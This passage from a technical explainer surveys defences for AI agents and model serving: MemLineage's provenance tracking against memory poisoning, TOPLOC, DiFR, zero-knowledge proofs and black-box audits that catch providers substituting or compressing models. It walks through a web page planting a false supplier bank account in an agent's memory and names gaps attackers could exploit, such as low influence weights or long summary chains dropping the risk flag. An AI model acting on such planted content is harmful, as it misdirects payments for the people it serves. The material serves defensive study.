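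The verifier also saves an evidence bundle containing the test results, the tool calls, the hashes and its own version number. The retailer can rerun the same tests if it changes the model, to see which skills still work. The bundle would also show an investigator why the verifier accepted a skill.

Huang and Huang assume that an attacker can influence the agent's tasks and feed it misleading tool results. They also consider tampered skills, logs and verifiers. Their protection depends on keeping the verifier and the evidence where the agent can't write to them. Their public prototype handles only simple cases, where one tool call solves the task and the correct answer is known exactly. It hashes each skill but doesn't sign the history, which they say real deployments would need to do. They describe how to evaluate the system but report no results, so we don't yet know how many bad skills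 it would stop.

Tests need to catch skills that fail in unusual cases without rejecting useful ones. *SkillAudit* has a language model read a skill's instructions and design tests to suit them. This method can test almost any skill, but it could miss behaviour that the instructions don't mention.

### MemLineage

Memory changes too often for a person to approve each entry, and signing the entries doesn't make them reliable. A web page might give a false bank account for one of the retailer's suppliers. The agent summarises the page, saves the account number as a note and signs the note with its own key. Three weeks later, it finds the note and pays the wrong account. The signature is genuine, but nothing records that the number came from a web page.

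Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, record each note's parents, the earlier material that the agent had in front of it when it wrote the note. Every source has a risk level from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, and every parent has a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the note. The new note's level is

risk(note) = max of risk(parent), over parents with w > τ

where τ is a threshold. Suppose the agent wrote the note from the web page (risk 3, weight 0.6) and the retailer's own supplier list (risk 0, weight 0.9). With a threshold of 0.3, both parents count, and the note gets a 3. The agent can still use it to answer questions, but a gate will refuse a payment based on it. Deleting an entry adds a marker to the log and leaves the original record in place, so nobody can quietly remove an inconvenient memory.

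In the threat model, the attacker can control web pages, documents or tool outputs and knows exactly how the defence works. The attacker can't steal keys, alter the model or take over the computer that runs the agent.

Ouyang and Hou tested three scripted attacks. Signatures alone stopped the one in which an outsider without a registered key planted a memory. They failed against the two in which malicious content reached memory through the agent's normal writing process, including the kind of summary described above. MemLineage stopped all three. In a test with a live model, with 20 trials each, the agent took the harmful action in 5 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, MemLineage's true failure rate could still be as high as about 16%.

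The paper also reports tests on six pairs of banking tasks and attacks. One of the six attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, and all six succeeded against a deliberately gullible one. With MemLineage, none succeeded against either agent. The most useful variant replaced the attacker's account details with those from a trusted bill, and the ordinary agent then completed five of the six tasks, compared with two without a defence. Writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking eight retrieved entries took 0.7.

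The weak point is the record of parents. If the agent's software leaves out the web page, or a model that estimates influence gives it a weight of 0.2, the note counts as trusted. Long chains of summaries cause the same problem. A weight that starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 30% at each step falls to 0.22 at the fifth, which is below the threshold, so the warning disappears. Counting every parent at full weight avoids this but marks more harmless notes as risky. A stricter mode closed all three gaps in scripted tests but also blocked legitimate reminders that had no recorded parent. Ouyang and Hou did not run a full test against attackers who adapt to the defence.

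### Changes that a file hash can't explain

An agent can also behave differently when none of its files have changed. A hidden instruction on a product page can affect it for a single session, and a long conversation can shift its focus. In both cases, every hash the loader checks will still be correct. MemLineage doesn't cover an instruction that the agent acts on immediately without saving, though a gate on actions can still limit the damage.

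Weight updates, by contrast, are easy to detect but hard to interpret. Changing one number alters the hash as much as retraining the whole model does. Testing the model's behaviour may not show how much has changed either. Qin and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 24 multiple-choice questions about acceptable actions, three times each. Both models chose the same answer to every question every time, so this test couldn't have detected if one had replaced the other.

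Whoever updates the weights can still sign a record of the update, including hashes of the old weights, the training data and the training code, along with test results from before and after. This would help an investigator repeat the training or return to the old weights, but determining the update's effects would still require testing. The retailer can make such a record only for a model it runs itself. If its agent uses a model over the internet, the retailer has no weights to hash, and its signed release can identify the model only by the provider's name for it.

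## Proving which model produced an output

The provider of an online model may not be running the model it names. It could send some requests to a cheaper model, or use quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that customers can't see any of this because they receive only text. Providers can also degrade a model by mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found it.

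In symbols, the provider claims that

y = F(W, x, r)

where W is the model's weights, x the input, r the seed for the random draws, F the calculation and y the output. This combines three claims:

- The provider used these weights and didn't compress or replace them.
- The model received this input, with no hidden instructions added.
- The calculation produced this output, and nobody shortened or rewrote it.

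One of these claims can be false while the others are true. For example, a provider could run the right weights but add a line to the prompt telling the model to recommend a certain supplier's boxes.

### Signed responses

The simplest evidence is a signature from the provider. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft proposal to the IETF, describes a signature that covers hashes of the answer, the prompt and the weights, along with the time and a single-use number. When Sharif wrote the draft in March, no production system signed each answer this way.

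The retailer still has to trust the provider, because a provider could run a small model and sign the hash of a large one. But if a test later shows that another model wrote the answer, the provider can't deny having signed that hash. By saving the hash with each order, the retailer could also check whether the provider reported a change of weights between June and December.

### Hardware attestation

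Some processors can vouch for the software they run:

1. The chip contains a private key, and its maker certifies the matching public key.
2. The chip loads the model's software into an enclave, an isolated area that the machine's operator can't read or change, and hashes the software.
3. The software creates its own signing key inside the enclave. The chip signs the matching public key along with the hash.
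4. The customer checks the chip's signature and compares the hash with the expected one, then uses the enclave's public key to check each answer.

The hash must also cover the weights, or the operator could load a different model into approved software. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes enclaves as fast, but customers have to trust the chip maker and the enclave's design. The hardware has to resist tampering by the provider, which is difficult because the provider usually has the machine in its own building. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could sign the hash of software that never ran.

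### Why the same model gives different results

An auditor with the weights could run the model again and compare its output with the provider's, but the two may differ even if the provider is honest. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If we keep three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. GPUs split long sums into parts, and the order in which they add the numbers can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the GPU is handling.

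These differences can change one token and, as a result, everything after it. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of a large Qwen model on the same prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the most likely token. Special software can fix the order of the sums, but only if both sides use the same hardware and programs.

When auditors regenerate a provider's answer to check it, one small difference can change the rest of the text. They avoid this by feeding the provider's finished answer into the model, which calculates its scores for every position in one pass, using the provider's own earlier tokens each time. This is also several times faster than generating the answer again.

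### TOPLOC

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a fingerprint of the model's internal values. Once every 32 tokens, it records the 128 largest values in the last layer, because rounding affects these least. To save space, it stores their positions and values as a polynomial. Exactly one polynomial of degree 127 or less passes through 128 points, so 128 coefficients are enough, and each record takes only 258 bytes.

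The auditor recomputes the values and allows for small differences. A computer stores each value as a power of two and some digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 powers differ, or if the digits differ too much on average. Honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 mismatched powers. Substituted models had at least 125, and even a short hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67 mismatches. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but its margin for distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit calculations was small.

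TOPLOC's main weakness is that it doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could write the answer with a cheap model, then run the expensive one over it once to make a valid fingerprint.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that used TOPLOC to check answers from untrusted computers, up to 100 times faster than those computers generated them. The project could also check a random sample. If an auditor checks 5% of answers and a provider cheats on 100 of them, there is a 0.6% chance that none of those 100 is checked.

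### DiFR

Token-DiFR, the main method in Karvonen and colleagues' paper, also checks the choice of tokens. The provider and the auditor use the same seed, so they generate the same random noise. In vLLM, the software adds noise to each token's score and picks the highest total, which is another way to do Gumbel-max sampling. For a token t that the provider returned, the auditor calculates

δ = maxᵢ(zᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (zₜ + T·gₜ)

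where z is a token's score, g its noise and T the temperature. Take the earlier scores of 2 for "late", 1 for "poor" and 0 for "faulty", with noise of 0.1, 1.6 and 0.3 and a temperature of 1. The totals are 2.1, 2.6 and 0.3, so the provider should have returned "poor", for which δ is zero. For "late" it is 0.5, and for "faulty" 2.3. Rounding differences usually change the choice only when two totals are almost equal, so most honest mismatches have a small δ.

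An honest provider and the auditor chose the same token 97% to 100% of the time in nearly all setups, and 95% in the worst one. When the provider compressed the weights to 4 bits, they still agreed 92% to 93% of the time. Even with the wrong seed, they agreed 76% to 85% of the time, because many tokens are nearly certain to be chosen whatever the noise.

A single token is therefore weak evidence, and the auditor has to average δ over many. With batches of 300 tokens, 4-bit compression produced a higher average than honest serving more than 99.9% of the time. For the hardest of the three models, equally clean separation with false alarms limited to 1% took up to 1,000 tokens. Detecting milder compression, which affected only the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The retailer's report might be long enough for such a test, but the covering note would be too short.

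A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares internal values as TOPLOC does. It detected 4-bit compression from only two tokens and matched TOPLOC's accuracy with 25% to 75% less data, but it shares TOPLOC's weakness regarding the choice of tokens.

Token-DiFR requires the weights, the seed and the provider's exact sampling method. Watermarking interferes with the check because an auditor without the secret key can't reproduce the randomness that the key controls. Sampling at a temperature of zero involves no randomness, so anyone can test an open-weight model this way today, although a provider could pass the test by behaving well only at that setting.

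In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tried this on five public services running Llama 3.1 8B. Groq and SiliconFlow produced results consistent with the precision they advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score shows only that something differs from the reference, so the auditor still has to find the cause.

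### Zero-knowledge proofs

A provider can publish a commitment to its model's weights, such as a Merkle root, and then give a customer a cryptographic proof that those weights turn a given input into a given output. The customer can check the proof without having the weights.

Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets a customer check a sum without adding up its terms. Suppose the provider claims that 3, 5, 2 and 4 add up to 14. The expression 3 − a + 2b gives these four numbers as a and b each take the values 0 and 1.

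1. The provider adds the cases b = 0 and b = 1 and sends the result, 8 − 2a. The customer tries a = 0 and a = 1, gets 8 and 6, and confirms that they add up to 14. She then picks a random value, a = 5, which gives −2.
2. The provider sends the original expression with a = 5, which is −2 + 2b. The customer gets −2 and 0 for b = 0 and b = 1, and these add up to −2 as they should. She picks b = 7, which gives 12.
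3. The provider uses its commitment to prove that the original expression equals 12 when a = 5 and b = 7.

To claim a false total of 15, the provider would have to send a different line in the first step. Two different lines meet at at most one point, so with billions of values to choose from, the customer's random pick will almost certainly expose the lie later. A sum of a million terms needs only about 20 rounds. For steps that aren't simple arithmetic, the provider proves that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.

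Proving takes a lot of computation because the proof has to cover every intermediate value in exact integer arithmetic, which AI chips aren't built for. Xia and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. Solberg's system, Sable, proves 4,096 tokens with the larger Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens, but the proof costs only about 6.4 cents to produce. It covers every generated token, the random draws and the point where the answer stops. It is 135 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

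Sable proves the output of a whole-number version of the model, so the provider has to serve that version. That version's most likely token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions, although whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored less than two percentage points below the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights.

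Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model's weights. Solberg reports that it processes about 111 tokens a second on one H100 chip with Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. A window of 1,024 tokens therefore takes about nine seconds, and by default the proof checks only the token that follows the window. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and its commitment can be used for only a limited number of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes that limit, but needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model of Maverick's size.

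A provider can save work by proving only part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs for a sample of layers and includes a single run with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which has 80 layers. If a customer picked eight layers at random, a provider that had skipped half of the 80 layers would go undetected about once in 380 attempts, but one that had falsified a single layer would go undetected 90% of the time.

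### Tests that need only the text

If the provider supplies neither records nor proofs, a customer can compare the provider's answers with those of a reference model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes ranking each of the provider's answers among answers the customer generates with the claimed model, typically 100 per prompt. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

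Such tests are less reliable when a provider replaces only some answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that an earlier test, which compares two samples of answers, did no better than chance when the provider replaced 20% of the answers. Honest providers also use different temperatures, repetition penalties and hidden system prompts, and a test that ignores these differences will raise false alarms.

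Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate the two. They measure how surprising each answer is to the claimed model:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ²

Here sₜ is the negative logarithm of the token's probability, Hₜ is its expected value under the model at that step, and σₜ² is its variance. The software first finds the temperature that brings the sum of the batch's z values closest to zero, which corrects for most differences that honest providers would show. It then counts the answers with a z above 3. In the main tests, it flagged a provider if more than 5 to 8 of 200 answers exceeded that threshold.

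The number of requests needed depends heavily on the substitute. These are the detection rates when another model secretly wrote 10% of the answers sold as Qwen3.8-27B, with answers of up to 400 tokens:

| Substitute | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release | 41% | 69% | 93% |
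| The same release, from its developer's platform | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows that passing a test does not prove honesty. With 200 short answers, the two older tests never detected a 10% substitution after Mei and colleagues adjusted them to tolerate honest differences.

Compression is harder to detect. With 200 answers of up to 30 tokens each, API-TAIL flagged services using 4-bit weights in at most 1.3% of audits. Those answers total up to 6,000 tokens, several times what Token-DiFR needed to detect 4-bit compression. API-TAIL does worse because without a shared seed, the auditor can't tell which token the model should have chosen. These tests also apply to a whole batch of answers, so the accountant can't use them to find out which model wrote a particular report.

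### Choosing a method

| Method | What the customer relies on | Largest model tested (parameters) | Cost | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed response | The provider's word | Any size | One signature per answer | Can't reveal a false claim |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker and the enclave | Depends on the hardware | Fast, according to Xia and colleagues | Fails if someone breaks the enclave |
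| TOPLOC | An auditor with the weights | 70 billion | 8 bytes and 0.26 ms per token, plus the check | None in tests, but misses text from another model |
| Token-DiFR | An auditor with the weights and the seed | 30 billion | Nothing for the provider, one pass for the auditor | Very few for 4-bit compression after 1,000 tokens |
| Cryptographic proof | Mathematics and the published commitment | 400 billion (FlashProve) | 41–50 times the computing time (Sable) | Soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³ (Sable) |
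| API-TAIL | The weights and a few hundred answers | 31 billion | Up to $0.16 and 8 GPU-minutes per 200 requests | Up to 6.9% false alarms; misses vary widely |

For an open-weight model, I would start with Token-DiFR at a temperature of zero, since it takes little compute and needs no help from the provider. With a closed model, the retailer has no weights to compare against and has to ask the provider for evidence. Hardware attestation is probably most practical for everyday requests, while a proof may be worth the extra computation for a few important ones. A watermark is evidence only that the provider was involved, because one key may cover many models.

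### Prompts, edits and wrong answers

Even if the provider proved which model produced each answer, the accountant would have only a PDF, which the agent may have assembled from dozens of answers. She would need the original prompts and outputs to connect the proofs to the PDF. If the retailer later changed a figure, the proof would remain valid for the original text. Comparing the two versions would reveal the change, but not who made it.

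The retailer may not want to share the prompts, which could contain customers' names. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes proofs that let an auditor check an answer against a commitment to the prompt without reading the prompt itself, though the provider still sees it. If the accountant checked the answer this way, she couldn't tell whether the prompt had instructed the model to blame the packaging. She also couldn't tell who wrote the prompt just by reading it, although a signed request, like those used for agent actions, could identify the key that signed it.

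The model can also run correctly and still give a wrong answer. If the sales database counted 300 returns twice, the return rate would be wrong, but the proof that the model calculated it would still be valid.
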